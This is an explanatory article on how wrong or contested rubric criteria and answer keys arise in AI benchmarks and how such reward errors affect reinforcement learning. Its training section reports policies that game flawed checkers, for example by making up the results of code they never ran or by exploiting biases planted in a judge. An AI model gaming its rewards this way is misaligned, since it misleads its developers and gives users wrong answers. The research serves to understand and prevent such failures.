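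One mistake can also make many answer keys wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. In one set of tax questions, the program that calculated the keys did not apply an instruction to replace negative results with zero. For one taxpayer, it subtracted 8,192 from 7,102 and carried forward -1,090. The key therefore gave a refund of $387 instead of a tax bill of $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 keys, or 9%. A rubric writer who reuses a mistaken criterion could similarly repeat the error across many rubrics.

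Xiao and Cai also separate wrong keys from keys that the question doesn't justify. In one benchmark's test set, they found 60 groups of questions with identical text but conflicting keys. The keys in a group can't all follow from the same text, but that doesn't show which is wrong. If the question lost a detail that once distinguished the cases, each key could have been right in its original setting, like a context-dependent criterion. Xiao and Cai chose many of their examples by hand and warn that these don't show how common such faults are.

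### How often do physicians grade the same answer differently?

The largest body of data on expert disagreement about rubrics comes from HealthBench, but it concerns how physicians applied the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each about whether one answer met one criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

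Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments. If they had done so at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. They disagreed less often than that, but they were far from unanimous.

When "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a total variance of 0.18. The study first uses a statistical model to estimate how much of this variance comes from each of three sources.

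| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular answer |

The remaining 81.8% of the variation includes differences in answer quality as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no separate term for the quality of each answer. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and that another doesn't, the difference between those answers is still counted in the remainder.

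The disagreement rate can be used to estimate roughly how much of the remaining 81.8% of the variance is disagreement about the same answer. Two verdicts on the same answer have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance is about 0.11, or 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4 percentage points that come from some physicians being stricter than others leaves about 60 points of disagreement. The other 22 or so reflect real differences between answers.

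The study also tested whether some criteria divide physicians more than others. The criterion being applied explained only about 4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, or 7% by another method, so disagreement wasn't concentrated in a few bad criteria.

Other factors also explained little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians disagreed slightly more often about criteria that called for more of a value judgment, but this and the lengths of the criterion and the answer together explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, partly because the study measured quality by the same votes, so an evenly divided vote counted as both middling quality and disagreement.

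The clearest result is the comparison by kind of uncertainty mentioned earlier, which covers 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, and the margin of error makes a large effect unlikely. But the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing details would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

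Physicians disagreed no more often where medicine itself is uncertain, probably because many of the criteria are about how an answer deals with uncertainty, not which treatment it recommends. Two doctors who prefer different treatments can agree that an answer described the evidence as unclear. If that is the reason, the result shows that doctors can agree on how to apply a rubric to an uncertain subject, not that they rarely disagree about medicine.

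### What the physicians weren't asked

All 60,896 judgments use HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* explains that each of these was applied to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of clinicians agreed that it was relevant. The physicians who graded the answers didn't judge the criteria themselves, so the 22.5% figure doesn't directly measure how often HealthBench's criteria are wrong or contested. It is least informative about the thousands of other criteria, each of which a physician wrote for a single conversation.

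In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians graded the answer. When they disagreed, there was no majority and nothing to show whether one had been careless or both had good reasons. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that might have changed the next day. The study cites research in which pathologists who re-examined the same borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

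Experts can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate, and the physicians disagreed in 1,258 (25%). If each answer either contained a factual error or didn't, one physician was wrong in every disagreement, so at least 12% of all their verdicts were wrong. Some may have disagreed about whether a loose statement counted as an error, but many of the disagreements probably came from mistakes.

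Experts can accept a benchmark's criteria and still disagree about whether answers meet them. PRBench's reviewers accepted 93.9% of its criteria, but when pairs of experts used the criteria to grade answers to 101 of its tasks, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59.

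## How can a wrong criterion be told from a contested one?

A reviewer needs more than a benchmark's overall fault rate to judge one doubtful criterion. The reviewer could have experts vote on it, ask them for their reasons, look for the criterion's source, or have a strong language model assess it. Each method gets a different kind of case wrong, so the order in which the reviewer uses them matters.

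### Counting votes

Suppose 20% of competent experts would reject a criterion that the other 80% accept. Two reviewers chosen at random will disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of cases. Five reviewers will disagree unless all of them accept the criterion or all reject it, so the chance of disagreement rises to 1 - 0.8⁵ - 0.2⁵, or 67%.

If 20% of experts hold a minority view, two reviewers will usually agree with each other and neither will mention it. Even a panel of five will include nobody who holds the view about a third of the time. A rubric maker would need 14 reviewers for a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it, or 59 if only 5% of experts did. In about 6% of five-person panels, at least three members will hold the minority view by chance, so the panel's decision may depend on which experts were available.

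Adding reviewers gives a better estimate of how many experts reject a criterion, but doesn't show why they reject it. Suppose a second criterion requires an outdated drug dose, and only 20% of experts have read the study that refutes it. Two reviewers will again split 32% of the time, and five will split 67% of the time. No number of votes can distinguish this wrong criterion from the contested one, because both produce the same pattern. The difference appears only when the other 80% read the study and change their minds about the dose, whereas the majority on the contested criterion already know what the minority knows and still disagree.

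Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, as the doctors who prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease showed. Kaul and Khurshid use HealthBench's data to show that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. They compared the two physicians' verdicts on the 5,105 factual-accuracy cases described earlier with those of GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians split | Both physicians: errors |
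|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two physicians and GPT-4.1 all gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, and Kaul and Khurshid assume that those verdicts were right. The data contain no independent check on the other 1,725 cases, so Kaul and Khurshid calculate accuracy under two opposite assumptions, both consistent with the votes. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all 1,725, its accuracy was 66.2% and the physicians' was about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 100% and the physicians' was about 79%.

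Neither extreme is likely, but the true value between them can't be determined from the votes. The range would be wider without the assumption that three matching verdicts are always correct. These votes were about answers, but a panel that votes on criteria has the same problem unless someone checks its verdicts against something outside the panel. A split vote is still an easy way to spot a criterion that needs a closer look.

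### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed a procedure in which people explain their labels and then reconsider the explanations. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give a pair more than one label and justified each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments in all. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense. The other annotators' judgments didn't count, so three colleagues couldn't outvote someone who still accepted their own explanation.

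One text in the dataset describes people who "made little effort, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia," to convert the local population. An annotator marked it as supporting the claim that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local people. The annotator's explanation was about a speaker who doesn't understand something, and seems to belong to a different pair of sentences. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected it. In a first-round vote, the split would have been one against three, the same as for a thoughtful dissenter.

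By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or 15%, were errors. Without them, each pair still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement was real. Agreement between the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the writers withdrew their own bad explanations. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that most of a writer's colleagues accepted. That last rise is poor evidence of better labels, because removing whatever colleagues reject will increase agreement even if the colleagues are wrong.

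The experiment also lets us compare votes and reasons directly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank all the labels from most to least suspicious, then counted the real errors in the top 100 of each ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 15 |
| How few of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35 |
| How few of the four annotators chose it | 42 |
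| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 47 |

Judging the explanations worked a little better than counting the four annotators' votes, and four trained people were more useful than a hundred untrained ones. GPT-4 came close to the human annotators in 2024, and current models are much stronger. But under every ranking the researchers used, more than half of the suspicious labels weren't errors. Most of the false alarms from GPT-4 and from the other annotators were valid labels for sentences that had more than one, so the usual mistake in judging someone else's reasons was to treat a contested label as a wrong one.

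Letting writers judge their own explanations avoids this mistake but allows the opposite one, because a person can go on believing a bad reason. Either the writer or most of the writer's colleagues rejected 153 explanations for the label "neither". In 92 of these cases, only the colleagues did. The procedure counts all 92 explanations as legitimate, although they may include errors as well as sound minority views.

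Errors that persist through review are a bigger danger with expert criteria than with sentence comparisons. An annotator comparing two sentences can see all the evidence on the screen, but a doctor who misremembers a dose will defend it until someone produces the source. To adapt the procedure for rubrics, reviewers would therefore need to receive the relevant studies, statutes or accounts between the two rounds.

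It would also be expensive. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs, or five minutes per pair, so four annotators together needed about 20 minutes per pair. At the $400 an hour that some attorneys earn for training models, 20 minutes costs more than $130, and a legal criterion would probably take longer to judge than a pair of sentences. Rubric makers can afford this for criteria that a cheaper check has already flagged, but hardly for every criterion.

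### Tracing a criterion to its source

Another approach is to require a source for every criterion. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPS* for 1,691 criteria that grade answers to 92 questions about lung cancer. They started with a major American guideline and added the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further layer of citations. They then froze the collection so that every criterion would rest on a known set of documents.

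A language-model agent writes the criteria. It turns a question into a search for a particular kind of patient, treatment, alternative and outcome. It looks first in guidelines, then in systematic reviews and randomized trials, and then in observational studies. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for example to a broader group of patients. It notes conflicts between sources, rates the certainty of the evidence as a GRADE panel would, and attaches citations to the criteria.

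The system also sorts invented patient cases by how well the evidence supports the decision they call for. It drops cases with no adequate support and labels the rest as fully or partially supported. Partial support is a useful warning that a criterion may be contested, because the evidence in these cases has gaps or conflicts. One such case is how to manage a lung nodule during pregnancy. Only seven of the 92 questions were partially supported.

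However, the agent prioritizes the higher-ranked source when sources conflict, so a criterion may still take one side of a dispute that the agent has detected. The frozen collection contains only sources reached through the guideline's citations, so it leaves out any later trial that refutes the guideline, and a criterion could be correctly cited but out of date.

Zhao and colleagues, whose AI auditor checks whether a criterion's evidence applies to the patient, handle dates better. They link each medical claim to an exact passage and record the document's version, region, patient group and thresholds. If a guideline changes, reviewers can find every criterion that relied on the old version, although Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested this on successive versions of a guideline. They also match a criterion's wording to the strength of its evidence, so "suggestive of" a disease doesn't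 become "diagnostic of" it.

When guidelines disagree, the team compares the patients and conditions each one covers, which is a good way to discover that a criterion depends on context. Independent experts settle any remaining disagreement. But the resulting criterion can look like any other, even if the dispute is still open. Most of the benchmark's sources are Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may lose credit. If such criteria carried a note that experts had to settle a conflict, later reviewers would know they may be contested.

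A source may also fail to address the question. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of a 28-year-old woman who had been hospitalized nine times in a year with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. She had an unusual variant in one copy of CFTR, the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a drug that acts on the protein this gene produces, and according to their published case report, her pancreatitis resolved.

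Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about whether ivacaftor would help her. The best answer was "effective, with low certainty". They applied two automated tests from a benchmark built on official drug labels. The first has a model check whether the proposed answer is correct according to the label, and the second has it check whether the remaining answers are incorrect. The answer "ineffective" passed both tests with the older Gemini model that the benchmark's makers had used and with two newer ones.

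Drug labels state what a manufacturer may claim about a drug in marketing. They don't cover off-label use, which is treatment for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. Such use accounts for 30 to 80% of prescriptions in some fields. Ivacaftor's label didn't cover this patient's case, and the models wrongly took that as evidence that the drug would fail. An auditor that works only from labels could mark a criterion requiring the answer "ineffective" as verified.

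When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose the best answer, but this is weak evidence because the report describes that same patient's recovery. In a more informative test, they attached the report to a question about an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, and Gemini correctly answered that ivacaftor would be ineffective. Gemini answered correctly both when the report applied and when it didn't, so its earlier mistake probably came from the document it had to treat as the truth. However, these were single examples, and the original benchmark also has pharmacists check its questions.

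### Using strong models as reviewers

A strong model can compare a criterion with far more of the literature than one expert remembers, and costs much less. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used such a model to audit the answer keys of medical exam questions. They had tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four collections, and selected 612 for the audit: the 107 that every model got wrong, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those every model got right.

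The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received each question with its options and its key but no information about how the twelve models had answered. After choosing its own answer, it put the key into one of five categories: correct, wrong, outdated, ambiguous or flawed, or correct although another option was just as defensible. Every key the auditor faulted then went to a second reviewer instructed to defend it. An objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, as happened with 125 of the 136 objections.

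| How the twelve models did | Keys audited | Wrong | Outdated | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-seven answer keys had an equally defensible alternative, and 22 were wrong. These shares don't apply to medical exams in general, because most of the questions were chosen for being difficult for models. A reviewer who could only mark keys "right" or "wrong" would have had to mark those 37 as one or the other.

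On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models got wrong, at least eight had chosen the same answer. The objection to the key stood in 59 of these cases and the audit upheld the key in the other 35, so the auditor didn't simply side with the other models. One of the 107 questions asked whether the Barthel index, a measure of disability, is adequate on its own for judging how stroke patients fare. The key was "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Agreement among models against the key is a good reason to recheck the key, but Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on similar text can share a mistake. No clinician has ruled on the 125 objections.

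Asking a reviewer to defend the key helps prevent a correct key from being marked wrong, but no reviewer was asked to challenge the keys that the auditor accepted. If experts dispute a question and the auditor favors the same answer as the key, it may miss the alternative. The auditor found no problems with the 60 questions that every model got right, which could mean that those keys are sound or that the auditor tends toward the same answers as the other models. A third reviewer, told to make the best case for one of the rejected options, could help separate these explanations.

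A model's objection is easiest to trust when someone can check it. If a model marks a step in a physics solution as wrong, a physicist can go through the calculation line by line. Many disputes about medical treatment or legal interpretation have no calculation to check.

Two models can also argue over a rubric. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used this method to write criteria for software documentation. One model drafts the criteria from a project's code and the change that users need to know about. It isn't allowed to justify a criterion merely by pointing out that the human writers included something. A model from a different family audits the draft. Where the two disagree, they return to the evidence, exchange arguments, and revise or remove any criterion they can't justify. The longest exchange the researchers inspected ran to 28 messages.

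On 21 tasks, the finished rubrics covered about 89% of what the projects' maintainers had independently asked for, with more weight on the important points. This is good evidence that the rubrics leave little out. It doesn't show how many of their criteria are wrong or one-sided, because a rubric could include everything the maintainers wanted and still contain several bad criteria. A debate also starts only if the two models disagree, so a position that both overlook is never debated.

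A study of answers to Thai bar exam questions suggests that this could happen often. Nagl reports that three examiners and 26 model judges graded the answers. The examiners disagreed on a point that the grading regulation did not cover. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range that followed from the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible, so someone who consulted all 26 would have concluded that the point was not in dispute.

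The Thai models had to give a score, though, and were not asked whether another reading was possible. The medical auditor had a category for defensible alternatives and used it 37 times in the objections that stood. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that asking made the difference, but asking a model for the best case against a criterion as well as its verdict takes almost no extra effort.

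Consulting more models helps less than one would expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to a finding that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading model judges carry only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula gives a sense of what this means. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. A rubric maker who has already consulted two or three different models will therefore probably gain more from one well-chosen human expert than from ten more models.

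### An order for the checks

Votes and model reviews are cheap enough to use on every criterion, so they are best for deciding which ones need attention. For a criterion that they flag, the evidence above suggests the following order:

1. Write down what the criterion claims and what someone who rejected it would say instead.
2. Look for a missing fact, such as the state, the date or the type of patient, that would end the disagreement. If there is one, the criterion is context-dependent.
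3. Find the source and read the passage. Check that it applies to this case, and search for newer or conflicting evidence. If the source doesn't address the question, treat that as no evidence for either side.
4. Give this evidence to the criterion's author and to an expert who leans the other way, and ask each for reasons. A model can help to find the best arguments for both sides.
5. Ask both experts which positions they would still defend. If neither would defend the criterion's position, it is wrong. If both positions survive, it is contested. If only the criterion's position survives, it is sound.

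The search for evidence comes before the request for reasons because people will sincerely defend a false figure until they see the right one. If the two experts can't agree on whether an argument holds up, a third should read both cases. A model shouldn't cast the deciding vote because, as with the Thai judges, a defensible minority position can easily disappear. If the third expert can't decide either, the criterion's status remains unresolved.

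Suppose a rubric for the woman with pancreatitis contains the criterion "States that ivacaftor would be ineffective for this patient". Three pharmacists have accepted it, but a model has generated an objection. The opposite position is that the drug might help her.

A sweat test could show whether the patient has cystic fibrosis, and a high enough result would make ivacaftor an approved treatment for her. But she declined the test, and the case description includes her refusal. Her doctors had to decide without the result, and anyone answering the question has to do the same, so the reviewer moves on to the evidence.

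The drug label doesn't cover her situation. A wider search finds the report of her recovery and research linking perhaps 30 to 40% of unexplained pancreatitis to changes in the CFTR gene. This evidence is weak, but all of it suggests a possible benefit.

The criterion's author notes that the label doesn't list pancreatitis as a use for ivacaftor. A specialist who is inclined to disagree replies that the label also has no statement that the drug fails, and that this patient got better on it. After reading the report, the author still believes the benefit is unproven but no longer defends the word "ineffective". Neither expert now defends the criterion, so it is wrong, despite three votes in its favor.

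The author then proposes a replacement for use with similar patients: "Advises against ivacaftor because the evidence is too weak." This is a new claim, so the reviewer repeats the steps. The author argues that one recovery could be a coincidence and that doctors shouldn't prescribe a drug because of it. The specialist argues that nine hospital stays in a year justify a carefully monitored attempt. Both have read and understood the same report. The replacement criterion is contested because they disagree about how much evidence a doctor needs before trying an unproven drug on someone who is very ill, and each accepts that a competent colleague could take the other side.

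## What does a wrong criterion do in training, and how should it be handled?

A criterion like the one that described ivacaftor as ineffective can stay in a rubric for months before anyone questions it. Until then, training favors the wrong answer whenever some of the policy's sampled answers meet the criterion and others don't. How far the damage spreads depends largely on whether the policy can generalize from the mistake.

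### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides reward errors into random and systematic ones. A judge that misreads one answer in ten by chance makes random errors, and nothing the policy does makes them more or less likely. A systematic error depends on the question or on something in the answer, so the policy may be able to learn it. A criterion that requires the wrong dose of a drug causes systematic errors, because it gives points to every answer with that dose and denies them to every answer with the correct one.

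Two rates describe how often a reward is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that don't. Together they give a number called Youden's index:

J = 1 - false-positive rate - false-negative rate

Suppose a judge rewards 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The gap between these rates, J, is 0.7, whereas a perfect judge would have a gap of 1. GRPO learns from this gap. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

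In their model, good answers become more common when J is positive, and errors only slow this down. The policy drifts when J is zero, and bad answers spread until they take over when J is negative. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model on Python tasks and randomly corrupted its rewards.

Some criteria state the opposite of the truth, such as "States that the drug is safe in pregnancy" for a drug that isn't. If every answer takes one side or the other, all the bad answers earn the points and all the good ones miss them. Both error rates are then 1, so J = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1 on that item, the strongest possible push in the wrong direction.

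A criterion with a wrong number has a less extreme J at first. Suppose a criterion requires 10 mg and the correct dose is 5 mg. Good answers never earn the points, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false-positive rate. Bad answers earn the points only if they say 10 mg, so if one in five does, J is -0.2. Training then makes 10 mg more common among the bad answers, which moves J toward -1.

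An average over a whole dataset can hide this. If 3% of criteria state the opposite of the truth and the rest work perfectly, the average J is 0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94, which looks harmless. But the policy can respond differently to each prompt, and J is still -1 on the faulty criteria.

### Which errors slow learning and which ruin it

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, published up to September 2026, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

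| Error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Rewards flipped by chance | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
| Systematic, with a trigger the policy can learn | Any answer containing a certain word passes | Accuracy stalls or collapses |
| Systematic, tied to particular questions | The answer key is wrong | Accuracy falls gradually or hardly changes |

Models can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. J was -1 on the reversed questions but 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and the model presumably learned skills from the correctly rewarded questions that also applied to the others. The tolerance varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the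 researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4 on average.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added faults to the program that checked the answers. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but it stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python".

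The difference came from the behavior that accompanied each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" then did the arithmetic, while models that learned to write "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up the result of running it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a correct checker. If it is positive, rewarding the trigger also rewards some good work, and training tends to stall. If it is negative and the trigger is common from the start, training collapses. If it is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger usually dies out, because the correct rewards discourage it before the faulty ones can spread it.

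A checker's error rate before training did not reliably predict the results of training. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any answer within a certain margor above or below the correct value. When they accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but the training results were worse, probably because the policy learned to err consistently in the accepted direction.

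Rejecting correct answers did less harm, provided the model could find another form of correct answer that the checker accepted. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But when a criterion requires the wrong dose, an answer that gives the correct dose fails in any language.

### A wrong criterion on a single task

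A criterion that is wrong on only one task belongs in the last row of the table. The policy can earn the points on that task by giving the wrong dose, but it can't earn points for the same mistake on other tasks, where the criteria are right. Gupta and Joshi describe errors of this kind as ones the policy "cannot exploit", which is true only of those other tasks.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics questions using the model's own wrong answers as the answer keys. The model earned 149% more reward on these keys than on correct ones, since it already tended to make those mistakes, but its accuracy on new questions fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all were.

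Some models also memorize wrong answer keys. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the share of wrong keys from zero to 90%. Llama's training reward on mathematics was similar throughout, which suggests it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones. Its accuracy on new questions was worse once half the keys were wrong.

A single wrong criterion will therefore most likely teach the model to answer that question, and others very close to it, incorrectly. A benchmark average would barely change, but a patient who asks about that drug could get the wrong dose.

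### Why the studies seem to disagree

Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive", while the experiment with reversed rewards makes it look almost harmless. Differences in the amount and kind of error explain much of the conflict. With 40% of the rewards reversed, 60% are still right. Zhu and Kang's main result comes from training with no correct keys, and their loss at 10% noise was small.

Zhu and Kang also corrected another team's claim that a model trained on entirely wrong keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. They rechecked the supposedly wrong keys and found that at least 16% were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't matched two forms of the same answer. A model trained only on the remaining wrong keys finished about 9 points below one trained on correct keys.

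Rising test scores don't prove that a model learned from its rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, nearly as much as correct ones. Researchers still dispute why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in more than half of cases.

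Youden's index (J) doesn't explain every result. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys, hardly any answer could match, so J was close to zero and the policy should only have drifted. Instead it ended up clearly worse than before training. Dividing by the standard deviation may be partly responsible, since one lucky match among 16 answers gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

### What carries over to rubrics

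Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where the reward is usually a single right-or-wrong verdict. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues list rubric-based rewards among the settings that still need testing.

The direction of the effect does seem to carry over. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) trained models on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 500 others, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on negated rubrics cut the score to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage. A drop is expected when J is negative, but the experiment negated every criterion, and a real rubric is more likely to have one wrong criterion among a dozen sound ones. As in the eight-answer example, the sound criteria limit the damage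 until the answers differ only on the wrong one.

In another respect, the mathematics results are probably too reassuring. Arithmetic questions share a method, so correct rewards on most of them can make up for wrong rewards on the rest. Isolated facts share no such method, so even a thousand sound criteria about other drugs won't teach the policy the right dose of a drug whose own criterion is wrong.

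### Errors among the best answers

A wrong criterion does the most harm if it misranks answers that are otherwise excellent. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a standard description in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards ends up with about 40% of the probability, and the lowest tenth with about 0.4%. Mistakes in ranking the lowest tenth hardly matter because the trained model will almost never give those answers.

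Suppose the reward reverses the order of the best 20% of answers and ranks all the others correctly. The answer with the highest reward is then only at the 80th percentile for quality, and the policy moves toward it as training continues. If the reward reverses the worst 20% instead, the best answer still gets the highest reward.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether criteria that better distinguish the top answers improve training. A model wrote rubrics for medical questions, then revised them after comparing pairs of answers. The policy trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger model's answers 21.7% of the time. Revising the rubrics based on one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, and revising them based on several varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34.4%. This supports the claim that distinctions among the best answers matter most, though the experiment didn't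 test the effect of wrong criteria. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the criteria on which the highest-scoring answers still differ.

### Rubric scores can rise while accuracy falls

A policy that learns to meet a wrong criterion scores higher, so a developer can't rely on disappointing scores to reveal the error. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores can improve while answers become less accurate.

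Researchers trained a model on medical rubrics using GPT-OSS-120B, their more accurate judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those from before training. When the three models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality, on a 7-point scale | Change after training |
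|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | -0.85 |
| Overall quality | -1.02 |
| Relevance | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | -2.91 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things to avoid. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They ran each training setup only once, and all the evaluators were models.

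They suspect the fault is missing criteria, not wrong ones. But the result means that a rising rubric score can't be taken as evidence that the rubric is sound. Removing a bad criterion when repairing a rubric can also leave this kind of gap.

### When one mistake becomes a habit

The damage can spread much further if the same mistake appears in many rubrics. Suppose 200 tasks about patients with a cough and fever all include the old four-hour antibiotic rule. The patients differ, but every task rewards urging antibiotics before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. The policy can learn this as a general habit and apply it to a new patient who actually has heart failure.

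*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process with a criterion that asks for a well-organized answer. A policy that learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary can meet that criterion on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. A misreading of what users want can spread in the same way. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a rubric based on a literal reading of "improve my Spanish", which rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. Training on this rubric would teach the model to follow the wording of a request and ignore its context.

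Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a mistake is likely to become a habit under two conditions. First, the policy must already show the behavior some of the time, or training has nothing to reinforce. An outdated guideline probably meets this condition, because the model will have learned it from years of medical text. Second, the behavior must not lose too many points on other criteria. If the same rubrics reward confirming pneumonia before treatment, they discourage the model from following the four-hour rule.

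Policies can quickly learn to exploit a flawed judge. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and policies were exploiting six of them within 68 to 478 training steps.

Fixing only some copies of the criterion may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker at one step in ten reduced a stall to a delay but did not prevent a collapse. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse, and even then the policy usually kept the habit and combined it with correct work. Someone who finds an outdated criterion should therefore look for every rubric that relies on the same guideline, including those that word the requirement differently.

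### Correct, delete, reverse or dilute

The table shows several ways to handle a criterion that reviewers have established is wrong, using the example of the criterion that requires 10 mg when the correct dose is 5 mg. As before, one in five bad answers gives 10 mg.

| Remedy | J on the dose | Which wrong answers lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | -0.2 | Those that say 10 mg, which gain points |
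| Correct it to 5 mg | +1 | None |
| Delete it | No signal | All of them |
| Reverse the sign, so that 10 mg loses points | +0.2 | Those that give another wrong dose or no dose |
| Reduce its points | -0.2, with less weight | Those that say 10 mg, which gain fewer points |
| Drop criteria at random | -0.2, at some steps only | Those that say 10 mg, whenever the criterion is active |

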